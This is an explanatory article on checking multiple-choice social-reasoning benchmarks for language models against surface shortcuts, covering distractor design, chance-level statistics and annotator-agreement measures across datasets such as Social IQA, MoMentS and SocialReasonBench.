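# Validating Multiple-Choice Social-Reasoning Benchmarks Against Surface Shortcuts

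## What a multiple-choice social-reasoning question tests and how a shortcut defeats it

A social-reasoning benchmark is a set of questions about what someone in a short story believes, wants, feels or will do next. Researchers use such benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They often choose the multiple-choice format because a computer can then score the answers without a human judge. The score, called accuracy, is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. High accuracy can mean that the model can reason about people, which is how researchers tend to interpret it, or that the model has picked up on differences in how the right and wrong options look.

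### The parts of an item

*Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of about 38,000 questions on everyday situations, gives this example. Alex spilled the food she had just prepared all over the floor and made a huge mess. What will Alex want to do next? The options are "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess".

The story, question and options together form an item. The gold label is the benchmark's record of the correct option, here "mop up". The other two options are distractors. In their critique of the multiple-choice format, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) describe distractors as plausible-sounding wrong choices that test for misunderstandings. By that standard, "run around in the mess" is a weak distractor, since it's hard to name a misunderstanding that would lead an adult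 to choose it.

A person who answers properly infers what the story leaves out: that the spill was an accident, that Alex sees the mess and dislikes it, that she would prefer a clean floor, and that mopping would get her one. Neither a mop nor a wish appears in the story, so the reader has to infer Alex's desire from the event and her action from that desire.

A reader who sees only the three answer options, without the story or the question, may still be able to guess the answer. One option mentions food, one mentions a mess and one is about cleaning, so presumably somebody spilled something, and people who spill things clean up. Whether this counts as cheating is debatable. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, discusses an item in which the correct option is a soda can and the distractors are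 styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A test taker who sees only these options might pick the can because it is the only drink, or might notice that the rest don't degrade, guess that the question is about recycling, and pick the can for that reason. The paper treats the odd-one-out guess as the real threat and the reconstructed question as less of a problem, because a model that reconstructs the question more or less answers the original item. Similarly, a reader who works out that Alex spilled something has used some social knowledge. But that reader hasn't followed a particular person through a particular story, and if the benchmark claims to measure that, the item still fails.

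### Theory of mind and construct validity

Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who introduced the term in a study of a chimpanzee, wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behavior. The standard test is a false-belief story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is gone. The person being tested has to say where Sally will look for the marble. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Children get this right by about age four, according to Leslie (1994).

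The chimpanzee, Sarah, in effect took a multiple-choice test. She watched videos of a person struggling to get at bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She was right on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff tried to rule out shortcuts. They balanced the left and right positions of the correct photograph, and the trainer left the room to avoid giving the answer away. Every video contained every object, so matching a stick in the video to a stick in the photograph wouldn't help. But Sarah had solved similar problems in her own cage, so she might have been completing a familiar sequence without thinking about what the actor wanted. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this experiment alone could not settle the matter.

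Multiple-choice social-reasoning questions have a construct validity problem. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Theory of mind is such an attribute. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to language models, defining construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. They reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity.

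Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. The same items could be decent evidence that a model knows how people behave after spills but poor evidence that it keeps track of beliefs. Messick also described two ways that something outside the construct can distort a score. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes scores too low. A child might fail the Sally story because it is hard to follow. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* recounts a control for this that Debbie Zaitchik devised in 1990. Sally photographs a ball in its first location, Anne moves the ball, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. The task is about as hard as the original but involves nobody's beliefs, so a child who fails both may have no particular trouble reasoning about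 minds. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high. Shortcuts cause this error because they are stray clues in the format that let some test takers answer correctly without the ability.

### Where the cue lies

In *MedQA-MM*, a study of medical image questions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a shortcut as a signal irrelevant to what the question is meant to test that allows above-chance answers without the intended reasoning. They apply this definition item by item, because the same feature can be a giveaway in one item and legitimate content in another. For example, an option's hostile tone is a giveaway if the question is what Alex will do next, but it is part of what is being tested if the question is which remark hurt Alex's feelings. They also caution that a usable shortcut in an item doesn't prove that a given model used it.

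The table groups shortcuts by where the cue appears. The last column lists the parts of the item that a guesser needs, so a tester can withhold the other parts and see whether accuracy drops.

| Where the cue lies | Example | What the guesser needs |
|---|---|---|
| Style or sentiment of the options | Two options are spiteful and one is kind; the guesser takes the kind one | Options |
| Relevance of an option to the question alone | The question is how Alex will feel, and "they need to practice more" is not a feeling | Question and options |
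| Word overlap with the story | The story mentions a key, and only one option contains the word "key" | Story and options |
| Position or length of the options | The correct option is usually the longest, or usually comes second | Options, plus a habit from other items |
| World knowledge | The question is how Robin will feel after winning a prize; "proud" needs no story | Question and options |

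Some of these cues are easy to compute. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, measure word overlap as the share of an option's words that also occur in the story or the question. In the item about Alex, "taste the food" scores two out of three, "run around in the mess" two out of five and "mop up" zero. A guesser who always picks the option with the highest overlap would choose "taste the food", and one who always picks the longest option would choose "run around in the mess". Both would be wrong, but a guesser who eliminates options that sound silly could still answer correctly.

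World knowledge is harder to classify as a shortcut, because people use it too. The question about Alex, for example, requires knowing that floors should be clean. World knowledge becomes a shortcut when it is enough to answer the question without the details of the story. Familiarity with the story can have the same effect. Messick's examples of irrelevant easiness include a reading passage that some test takers already know well. Similarly, a model whose training text included the Sally story many times could answer "basket" from memory, whether or not it can work out what Sally believes.

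### Why social items are especially exposed

An arithmetic question can have answers that look plausible but are wrong, such as 54 or 58 for seven times eight. Social questions rarely have such answers. In their critique of the multiple-choice format, Balepur and colleagues reproduce an item that asks how Ash will feel after passing a test on the second try. The options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud". The gold label is "accomplished", but any of the three could be right, depending on what Ash is like and how much the test mattered.

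A writer who wants only one defensible answer has to make the distractors unlike what a reasonable person would do, and the easy way is to make them rude, gloomy or strange. In another Social IQA item, Remy is checking into a hotel, and the question is what she will want to do next. One option is "lose her credit card". Nobody wants that, so the option is wrong whatever the story says. Sap and colleagues knew that writers did this and countered it partly by reusing correct answers to other questions about the same story as distractors.

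The question writer faces a trade-off, because making distractors reasonable enough that they aren't easy to spot raises the risk that the gold label is arbitrary. Human examinees also exploit unreasonable distractors, and *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) lists quickly eliminating absurd options among their strategies.

### Chance level and standard error

To know whether a guesser is exploiting something, we need to know what blind guessing would score. With k options, this chance level is 1/k, or 33.3% for three options. *EgoTools* (2026), a benchmark on tool use in first-person video, has eight options per item, so its chance level is 12.5%. If the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/k over the items.

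A shortcut can raise a score well above chance even if it only eliminates one option or works on only some items. Suppose a model has no social ability but can spot one absurd distractor in every three-option item. It can guess between the other two options and score about 50%. If a cue instead reveals the answer on 40% of the items and the model guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is 0.4 + 0.6/3, or 60%.

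A blind guesser won't hit 33.3% exactly, though. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible items, so that any score is an estimate with some noise in it. If p is the accuracy, written as a fraction, and n is the number of items, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. The development set of Social IQA, the part that researchers use while they are still adjusting a model, has 1,954 items. With p = 1/3 the standard error is √(0.2222/1954) = 0.0107, or about 1.1 percentage points. Blind guessing would land between roughly 31.2% and 35.4% in 95 tries out of 100. A model that sees only the options and scores 40% is therefore almost certainly reading something in them. On a test of 100 items the standard error is 4.7 points,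 and the same 40% could easily be luck.

The same arithmetic works for a single word. Shinoda and colleagues look for words that appear in correct options more often than chance allows. If "apologize" occurred in 300 options of a three-option benchmark and 135 of them (45%) were correct, that rate would be more than four standard errors above the 33.3% expected by chance, since the standard error for 300 options is 2.7 points. The word would be worth checking, although anyone who tests thousands of words will find some high values by accident.

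The formula assumes independent items, but social benchmarks often attach several questions to one story, and a model that misreads the story may miss all of them. If the answers within a story are all right or all wrong together, each story counts as a single observation. In that case, if 1,954 items came from only 400 stories, the standard error of a 60% score would be 2.4 points instead of 1.1. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlations within each story. On real reading-comprehension data, it was up to three times as large as the simple one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula also tends to understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, now automates this kind of analysis, which has been slow to spread. Only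 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Which stages a builder can check

Builders can check a benchmark at nearly every stage of its construction. Before writing items, they can define the construct, deciding, for example, whether the test is about predicting actions or tracking false beliefs. During writing, people or software can compare each distractor with the correct option. *EgoTools* screens single items for near-duplicate options and heavy word overlap between question and answer, screens the whole collection for uneven answer positions and lengths, and sends failures back for rewriting or to a human reviewer. People can then answer the finished items, which tests the gold labels and supplies a human baseline, and rate how plausible each option is by itself. Builders can also give a model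 only part of each item, then repair or drop the items it still solves. At the scoring stage, they can shuffle the options and report a standard error. After release, other researchers can rewrite a story so that a different option becomes correct and see whether the model's answer changes to match.

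## Writing wrong answers that read like right ones

Most builders of social-reasoning benchmarks pay people to write the items, including the wrong answers. To write a wrong answer, someone who knows what makes sense in the story has to come up with something that doesn't but still sounds natural. People who do this repeatedly settle into habits, and a model can learn to spot the wrong answers from those habits.

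### How invented answers give themselves away

An early demonstration used a test called the story cloze task. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read the first four sentences of a story and wrote two endings, one that fit and one that didn't. In one story, John acts silly to impress a girl at work, and she tells him to grow up. In the right ending, she gives him a second chance. The wrong ending is "John was happy about being rejected."

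The same person wrote both endings, so differences between writers couldn't give the answer away, and each ending had to be realistic when read by itself. As a further check, nine simple programs were run on the task, and all scored at about chance.

In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a simple classifier to tell right story endings from wrong ones without seeing the story. It used the length of the ending, short sequences of letters, and short sequences of words in which a part-of-speech tag replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. When it judged endings one at a time, its accuracy was 64.5%, against 50% for guessing. When it had to choose between the two endings of a story, it reached 72.4%, 2.3 points below the best system of the time.

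None of the differences it relied on was large. Right endings averaged 8.75 words and wrong ones 8.47. Right endings had more pronouns and more uses of "and", while wrong ones more often began with a name and had more negative words, such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues point out that lies, too, tend to have fewer pronouns and more negative words than truthful text. They suggest that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different state of mind, but they didn't test that.

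A year later, *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found the same problem in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. To create the data, workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that was definitely true given the first, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. A classifier that saw only the workers' sentences classified 67% of them correctly on one dataset and about 53% on another. Always choosing the most common category would have scored about 35%.

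To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and category:

PMI(word, category) = log [ p(word, category) / ( p(word) p(category) ) ]

This measure is zero if the word and the category are unrelated and positive if they occur together more often than expected by chance. "Nobody", "no" and "never" were signs of a false sentence. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some habits seem to have come from the instructions, which included a worked example that paired "Two dogs are running through a field" with the true sentence "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five strongest signs of a true sentence in that dataset.

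If instructions to writers can cause the problem, better instructions might prevent it. Writers for COPA, a test in which a model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, were told to be as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. When Schwartz and colleagues applied their story-ending classifier to COPA, it scored 53.2%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is encouraging, but they acknowledge that COPA's smaller size, only 1,000 questions, could explain part of the drop from the classifier's story-ending score.

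### Borrowing the answer to a different question

Sap and colleagues knew of both results when they built Social IQA, so they took some of their distractors from correct answers to other questions.

The process starts with ATOMIC, a database of 24,000 short events and their likely causes and effects. A worker turns an event such as "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor" into a complete sentence, "Alex spilled food all over the floor". In the next task, a worker expands this sentence into the short story, edits an automatically generated question ("What will Alex want to do next?") if it needs to be more specific, and writes two correct answers. The worker is also asked to write two wrong answers, the handwritten distractors, that resemble the correct ones in topic, length and style but are subtly incorrect. Workers can still fall into the habits described above when they write these distractors.

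A separate task supplies the question-switched answers. Workers see the same story with a different question, "What did Alex need to do before this?", and write two correct answers to it. For Alex these include "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat". Slippery hands are a sensible explanation of how the food ended up on the floor, but they are a wrong answer to what Alex will want to do next because they come before the spill. Since the worker wrote the phrase as a correct answer, it shouldn't show the signs of a deliberately written wrong one.

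The builders now have four wrong answers and need two. They pick one of the correct answers at random and keep the two wrong answers that it entails least. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Clean the floor" would be a bad distractor beside "mop up", since anyone who mops up is cleaning the floor. Sap and colleagues credit *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), which introduced a dataset of commonsense questions about images, with inspiring this step. The rule can leave out question-switched answers entirely. In the published item about Alex, both distractors, "taste the food" and "run around in the mess", look handwritten.

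To check whether question switching worked, Sap and colleagues compared the emotional tone of the three kinds of answer. They used a lexicon of 20,000 English words that people had rated for valence (how pleasant the word is), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much control it conveys). For each of these they computed Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings of two kinds of answer divided by the standard deviation of the ratings:

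d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s

By convention, a value between -0.2 and 0.2 is small. Question-switched answers differed from correct ones by at most 0.1. Handwritten distractors differed more in valence and dominance, though all three kinds of answer were about equally intense.

A difference of 0.1 helps a guesser very little. If the ratings follow a bell curve and correct answers are more pleasant on average, a guesser who always picks the more pleasant of a correct and a question-switched answer will be right about 53% of the time instead of 50%. But tone is only one kind of cue, and the story-ending classifier did well by combining many differences about this small. A model that Sap and colleagues trained on the options alone still scored well above chance.

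Question switching also creates its own cue, because an answer to one question may be the wrong kind of answer to another. Few people want to have slippery hands, so a reader can rule out that option without reading the story. Sap and colleagues limited this problem by switching only to a similar type of question. "Get ready to eat" is a much better distractor because it is a normal thing to want, and only the story makes it wrong. It may even be too plausible, since somebody who has just dropped her dinner could reasonably want to find something else to eat.

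DeSIQ, a later revision of a video benchmark, also swaps in answers from other questions. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a set of 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task, includes one task that avoids the mismatch by asking the same question about two people. In one story, Xiaohong is supposed to help her club prepare for an event but visits a friend instead. One item asks how the friend will feel and the other how the club members will feel, and both offer "angry", "proud", "grateful" and "regretful". The right answer is "grateful" for the friend and "angry" for the club members. A guesser who sees only the options can't tell the two items apart, and will on average get no more than one of the two right.

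### Reversing the correct answer

A distractor can also answer the same question as the correct option but take the other side. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, built a 500-item test from posts on a Reddit relationship-advice forum. GPT-3.5-turbo condensed each post into a story and turned the five most popular replies into the correct answer. It also wrote reversed answers, which disagree with the correct answer but remain reasonable. The researchers pooled these with question-switched answers and kept the three that the correct answer entailed least. They then had experts remove items that didn't have exactly one correct option. Both kinds of distractor differed from the correct answers by less than 0.1 in valence, arousal and dominance.

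A reversed answer addresses the question, so nobody can dismiss it as irrelevant. It can also expose models that favor friendly answers regardless of the situation. Xu and colleagues examined 50 errors from each model and found that this habit was the main cause for most models, which would, for example, recommend tolerance however serious the harm. If the forum's advice was to be firm, a reversed answer gives such a model a friendly option to choose.

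The weakness is that people disagree about advice. Suppose a roommate plays loud music during exam week. "Talk to her tonight" and "put up with it until Friday" are opposites, and both are defensible. The gold label then depends on which answer Reddit users upvoted, and an expert who removes ambiguous items has to decide whether the less popular advice is actually wrong.

GPT-3.5-turbo, which wrote the options, scored highest of the 13 models tested, at 55.2%, slightly ahead of the generally stronger GPT-4 at 54.4%. It may have had an advantage on its own text, but this gap is no evidence of one, because the standard error with 500 items is over two points.

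*EgoToM* (2025), a benchmark of first-person videos, also uses a model to write both the correct and the wrong options. GPT-4 Turbo reads a written narration of a clip and states the person's goal, belief and next actions, which become the correct options. It then writes alternative goals, beliefs and actions as the wrong ones. This removes the habits of human writers, but model-written distractors have their own flaws.

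### Endings that are all possible

For *Possible Stories*, Ashida and Sugawara (2022) asked workers to write alternative endings that could also happen, instead of wrong answers. The five-sentence stories came from the same collection as those in the story cloze task. In one story, Cindy plants vegetables and puts up a short fence because there are hungry groundhogs nearby. In the original ending, the groundhogs climb over and eat her seedlings. In the alternatives, the fence keeps them out but something else eats the vegetables, Cindy adds spikes that work, or no groundhog gets over and she has a good harvest.

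Other workers then wrote questions that each have one of the endings as the answer. One question is what would happen if there were other hungry animals, and the answer is that something else eats the vegetables. Another is which outcome would be best for Cindy's crops, and the answer is the good harvest. Every question has the same four endings as options, so an ending that is correct for one question is a distractor for another, and its style can't show whether it is correct for a given question.

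That argument holds fully only if each ending is correct equally often, but the workers could choose which endings to write questions about. In only 6.5% of the stories was each of the four endings the correct answer to at least one question. Even so, the options reveal very little about which answer is correct. The table shows the accuracy of DeBERTa-large, a language model that Ashida and Sugawara trained separately on their own dataset and on three older reading tests, each time with different parts of the items removed. All four datasets have four options per item, so chance accuracy is 25%.

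| Dataset | Full item | Without the story | Options only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible Stories | 88.5% | 86.4% | 29.1% |
| RACE | 87.9% | 60.1% | 46.6% |
| QuAIL | 81.7% | 51.8% | 39.6% |
| CosmosQA | 87.8% | 72.5% | 57.2% |

Possible Stories has by far the lowest score in the last column, but by far the highest in the one before it. Removing the story lowers the model's score by only about two points, because anyone can pick the best outcome for Cindy's crops from the four endings without knowing about the fence. The cue is now in how the options match the question, rather than in the options themselves. One worker complained that it was practically impossible to write questions that required the story, except perhaps for small children. The dataset may be fine for testing whether a model understands what a condition implies, but it would be a poor template for a benchmark meant to measure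 whether a model follows what happens to a particular person.

### A language model that checks the writer

These methods all change what the writer is asked to produce. Another option is to let people invent wrong answers and warn them when an answer gives itself away. Gururangan and colleagues suggested in 2018 that dataset builders could use a model to flag overused tricks as the data came in. *MoMentS* (Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for a benchmark of 2,335 questions about characters in short films.

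The researchers had already tried having workers write questions and distractors by themselves in a first pilot, but models could answer over half of the items without the film. The problem persisted when the researchers then rewrote the distractors themselves, so knowing about the habits doesn't seem to be enough to avoid them.

In the final version, the writer enters three distractors on a website, and the site sends the question and the four options to a language model. The model doesn't see the film or a transcript. It answers six times, with the options shuffled each time. If it picks the correct option at least five times, the site flags the distractors as biased. The model was GPT-4o-mini for the first 800 questions and the stronger GPT-4o after that.

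We can work out how strict this is. If the model picks the correct option with probability p, independently each time, the probability of a flag is

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

At p = 0.25 (pure guessing), the site flags fewer than 1 in 200 sets, so writers rarely get a false alarm. It flags 23% at p = 0.6 and 66% at p = 0.8. Real answers from one model aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the check catches blatant giveaways and misses many weaker ones.

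The results are consistent with this. Villa-Cueva and colleagues gave four other models the questions and options without the films. The models scored between 55% and 61% on the pilot items and between 35% and 40% on the final benchmark. None of the four was GPT-4o, the model used for flagging, so the writers hadn't simply learned to fool that model. But chance is 25%, so some cues remain. One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 36% without the film and only 44% with the relevant clip and its transcript.

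It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the flagging, because much else changed after the pilot. The pilot workers came from an online platform, worked under time pressure, and each had to cover seven mental abilities. The later writers each specialized in two or three, got weekly feedback, and spent alternate weeks writing distractors for each other's questions. No group worked under the new conditions without the flagging, so the drop of roughly 20 points is the combined effect of all these changes.

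### How close is too close

A check like this will miss a distractor that is just as correct as the gold label, because that distractor also stops a model from finding the "right" answer. A writer could therefore avoid flags by making items ambiguous. In MoMentS, reviewers checked weekly for distractors that were technically correct, and three people who had watched the films averaged 86% on a sample of 100 items, so ambiguous items can't have been very common.

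Every method in this section faces a trade-off between distractors that are easy to spot and gold labels that are arbitrary. Ashida and Sugawara examined this trade-off in a small pilot. For ten stories, they assembled six sets of endings, ranging from very similar to very different as measured by sentence embeddings. They expected that writers would struggle to find a question with only one answer if the endings were very similar, and that a model might choose the ending worded most like the story if they were very different. They settled on the second most different set, a judgment call that doesn't remove the trade-off.

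Dropping entailed answers in Social IQA is also a compromise. It protects the gold label by removing the candidates that overlap most with it in meaning, but some of those would have been the hardest to rule out by guessing.

Tong and colleagues deliberately include distractors that closely resemble the correct option, and their records give some idea of the problems this causes. Two annotators answered each question independently, and a researcher then decided which questions were defective. In a task about the mistakes people make when they rely on a single sense, the annotators agreed on 71% of the questions, and 28% were defective. In a task about people who like different foods, they agreed on every question, and none were defective. Close distractors probably explain part of the difference, but the defects also include badly worded questions and wrong gold labels, and the paper doesn't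 give separate counts. In another task the options were numbers, and GPT-5.1 repeatedly failed to produce usable ones, so a researcher had to set them by hand.

Simple arithmetic shows why builders accept some ambiguity. Suppose a fraction c of the items have a giveaway, and a fraction a have two equally defensible options. With k options per item, a guesser who spots every giveaway scores c + (1 − c)/k. A perfect reasoner scores 1 − a/2, because the gold label on an ambiguous item is the other option half the time. The benchmark can only distinguish models that score between these two values.

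In a hypothetical four-option benchmark, the range between a guesser's score and a perfect reasoner's depends on *c*, the share of items that surface cues give away, and *a*, the share with a second defensible answer. With careless distractors (*c* = 0.4, *a* = 0), the guesser gets 55% and the perfect reasoner 100%, a range of 45 points. With closer distractors (*c* = 0.1, *a* = 0.2), the scores are 32.5% and 90%, and the range grows to 57.5 points. If the distractors are nearly identical to the correct option (*c* = 0.02, *a* = 0.8), the range shrinks to 33.5 points, and most of the items are unfair. A builder can estimate *c* by giving a model only part of each item. Estimating *a* requires people to read the whole story and say which options they would accept.

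## Human answers: correct labels, agreement and baselines

Only people who read the whole item can judge whether it has one defensible answer. Most benchmark papers report some human review, but they often conflate deciding the gold label, checking whether independent readers choose the same option, and measuring a human baseline by having people take the test as a model would.

The same group shouldn't supply the correct labels, the agreement figures and the human baseline, because its scores would be partly circular. Suppose three people click at random on three-option items, and the builder takes any option that at least two of them chose as the correct label. At least two will agree by chance on 7 out of 9 items, on average. If the builder drops the other items and grades the same clicks against these labels, the three people will average 71%, while new people clicking at random would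 average 33%. Real reviewers don't click at random, but grading them against their own votes inflates their scores too. Reviewers may also remember labels they have checked, and those who have discussed the hard cases will agree more than strangers would.

### Where gold labels come from

Social IQA gets its gold labels by majority vote. Sap and colleagues had three workers answer each training item, and they put the development and test items through a second round with five workers. They discarded items without a majority.

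A majority is easy to reach by chance. Three workers clicking at random produce one on 78% of three-option items, and five produce one on 63%. Voting does correct careless mistakes. If each worker independently picks the right option 80% of the time, the majority of three is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. But a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote yield the same label, so the label alone doesn't show how much the workers agreed. The item about Ash got through validation even though Ash might feel relieved, accomplished or proud after passing a test.

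Some benchmark builders give more weight to reliable annotators. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses real counseling, emotional-support and persuasion conversations. In one of its two tasks, a model reads part of a conversation and picks the statement that best describes a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. The researchers had 22 paid verifiers check the options and combined their answers with the Dawid-Skene algorithm (1979). The algorithm starts from provisional labels, estimates each annotator's error rate against them, recomputes the labels with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats until the labels settle. One reliable annotator can then outvote two unreliable ones. However, the algorithm estimates reliability only from agreement with other annotators, so it will rate a minority with a different but sensible reading as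 unreliable.

Tong and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-5.1, to generate most of their items along with answers. A mismatch between its answer and the human annotators' was one reason to revise or drop an item. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it misses any that the annotators and GPT-5.1 share. Also, of the 22 models they later tested, only GPT-5.1 could cause an item to be revised or dropped by disagreeing with the annotators.

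A label can also come from outside the review. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has 532 six-option items about clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story branches with the player's decisions. An item might ask what would have happened if a character had refused a request, and the game's script and flowchart contain the answer. Reviewers' votes don't set these labels, so comparing people's answers with them is an independent test. About 56% of the labels can be looked up directly, and the rest take a short chain of inference from the same records.

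The 21 items on moral dilemmas are an exception. The game has no right answer to them, so the gold label is the option that most players chose. Huang and colleagues make clear that this label reflects how players pursue the game's rewards, not what is morally right. A model can therefore be marked wrong for picking the more ethical option.

### Correcting agreement for luck

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two people choose the same option. People who guess will sometimes match, though, and they match more often when there are fewer options. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

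κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. p_e is the product of the rates at which the two people choose an option, summed over all options. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for agreement below it.

Huang and colleagues checked agreement by having five members of their own team answer the same 50 items. On average, two annotators chose the same option 77.8% of the time. The website shuffled the six options, so each position was about equally likely to be chosen and p_e was about 1/6:

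κ = (0.778 − 0.167) / (1 − 0.167) = 0.73

With three equally used options, p_e would be 1/3 and the same raw agreement would give a kappa of only 0.67. With two, kappa would be 0.56. Raw agreement can also be calculated from kappa. Sap and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for Social IQA, which has three options. If workers used the three positions equally, pairs of them agreed about 80% of the time, slightly more often than Huang's annotators, even though their kappa is lower.

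Cohen's kappa is defined for exactly two annotators. With more, researchers can average it over all pairs. *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022), a study of how people label laughter, does this. Sap and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, but three workers answered each item, so their figure is presumably an average of this kind.

Fleiss' kappa, which Huang and colleagues used, handles any number of annotators as long as every item has the same number of answers. For an item that n people answered, its observed agreement is the share of pairs that match:

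P = Σ n_j(n_j − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n_j is the number of people who chose option j. A 4–1 split gives 12/20, or 0.6, and a 3–2 split gives 0.4. The chance term comes from everyone's choices pooled together. Because Cohen's version lets each annotator have different habits, Fleiss' kappa isn't strictly an extension of it, as *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out.

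Krippendorff's alpha compares how much annotators actually disagree (D_o) with how much they would disagree by luck alone (D_e), and equals 1 − D_o/D_e. It allows missing answers, which are normal when each crowd worker does a different small set of items. It can also count near misses as smaller disagreements, so it works for ratings on a scale, such as how plausible each option is. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, recommends choosing a measure based on the type of data, the number of annotators and whether answers are missing.

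All of these coefficients can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. In SocialReasonBench, for example, the software that generated the items always stored the correct option first, and the options were shuffled later. On the 50 shared items, the annotators were right 87.6% of the time on average. If Huang and colleagues had computed kappa from the stored positions of those same answers, nearly everyone would have appeared to favor the first option. Chance agreement would have been about 0.77, and kappa about 0.03.

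Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to this problem. It replaces the chance term with

p_e = Σ π_j(1 − π_j) / (k − 1)

where π_j is the overall share of answers that went to option j and k is the number of options. For the stored positions AC1 would be about 0.77, and for the shuffled ones about 0.73. Yadav and colleagues chose AC1 for this reason, and report values from 0.88 to 0.92 for their verifiers.

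The raw counts are often more informative than the coefficient. In Huang's check, all five annotators chose the same option on 26 of the 50 items. The 77.8% figure implies that at least 17 of the other 24 items had a single dissenter. The majority answer matched the gold label on 49 items, and the annotators' individual accuracy ranged from 80% to 96%. So the group was really split on few items, and most of the disagreement looks like individual slips.

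Fifty items is a small sample, though, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.73 runs from 0.65 to 0.81. By a common convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, but James notes that such thresholds aren't universally accepted.

### What reviewers can agree on

Agreement among reviewers is necessary for good labels but doesn't guarantee them. An agreement coefficient only compares reviewers with each other, so it doesn't show whether they all chose a wrong answer, or all chose the correct one for a bad reason.

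Every reviewer of the item about Remy at the hotel will reject "lose her credit card", even without following the story. If the other distractor were equally silly, agreement would be perfect. The easiest way to raise kappa is therefore to write bad distractors, and a builder who keeps only the items with the highest agreement may be selecting items that can be answered without following the story. Reviewers who know how the distractors were made also have an advantage. Huang's annotators couldn't see which type of distractor each option was, but as members of the author team they may have known what the types look like.

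Reviewers can also share a cultural assumption. Suppose a question asks why a dinner guest turns down a second helping. In some places most people would say that the guest is full, and in others that the guest is being polite and expects the host to insist. Five reviewers from the same place could agree completely on either answer. This is a concern in these studies because the groups are narrow. Tong and colleagues used graduate students in philosophy and artificial intelligence, and Huang and colleagues used themselves. A second group from somewhere else would be a better check than more people from the first.

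What reviewers agree about also matters. For *AffToM*, a benchmark about emotions in short dramas and film clips, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had four students rate items from 1 to 5 on whether the answer was reasonable, whether the question needed the video, how good the distractors were and whether the question was valid. The team dropped items that averaged below 3.5. On a sample of 100 items, the students' agreement was above 0.80 on all four scales.

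That figure is an intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between items. The version they used describes the average of all four raters, which is more stable than individual ratings, so the overall value of 0.824 corresponds to about 0.54 for a single rater. The figure also doesn't measure how often people choose the same option. The students agreed on which items were good, which is useful, but they could have done so after seeing the gold label.

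### Baselines that measure different things

A human baseline should measure how well people do under the same conditions as models. The papers call all of the scores below human performance, but the scores come from very different tests.

| Source | Who answered | What they answered | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues | Three new crowd workers | 900 development and 900 test items | 87% and 84% | 33.3% |
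| Huang and colleagues | Five authors | 532 items, one answer each | 89% | 16.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Five graduate students | 250 items, one answer each | 88.8% | 25% |
| Yadav and colleagues, lay participants | Three participants per item | 900 items | 32.3%, 24.3% and 24.0% by type of conversation | 25% |
| Yadav and colleagues, experts | A counselor and a co-author | 20 items from a different task | 100% and 80% | 25% |

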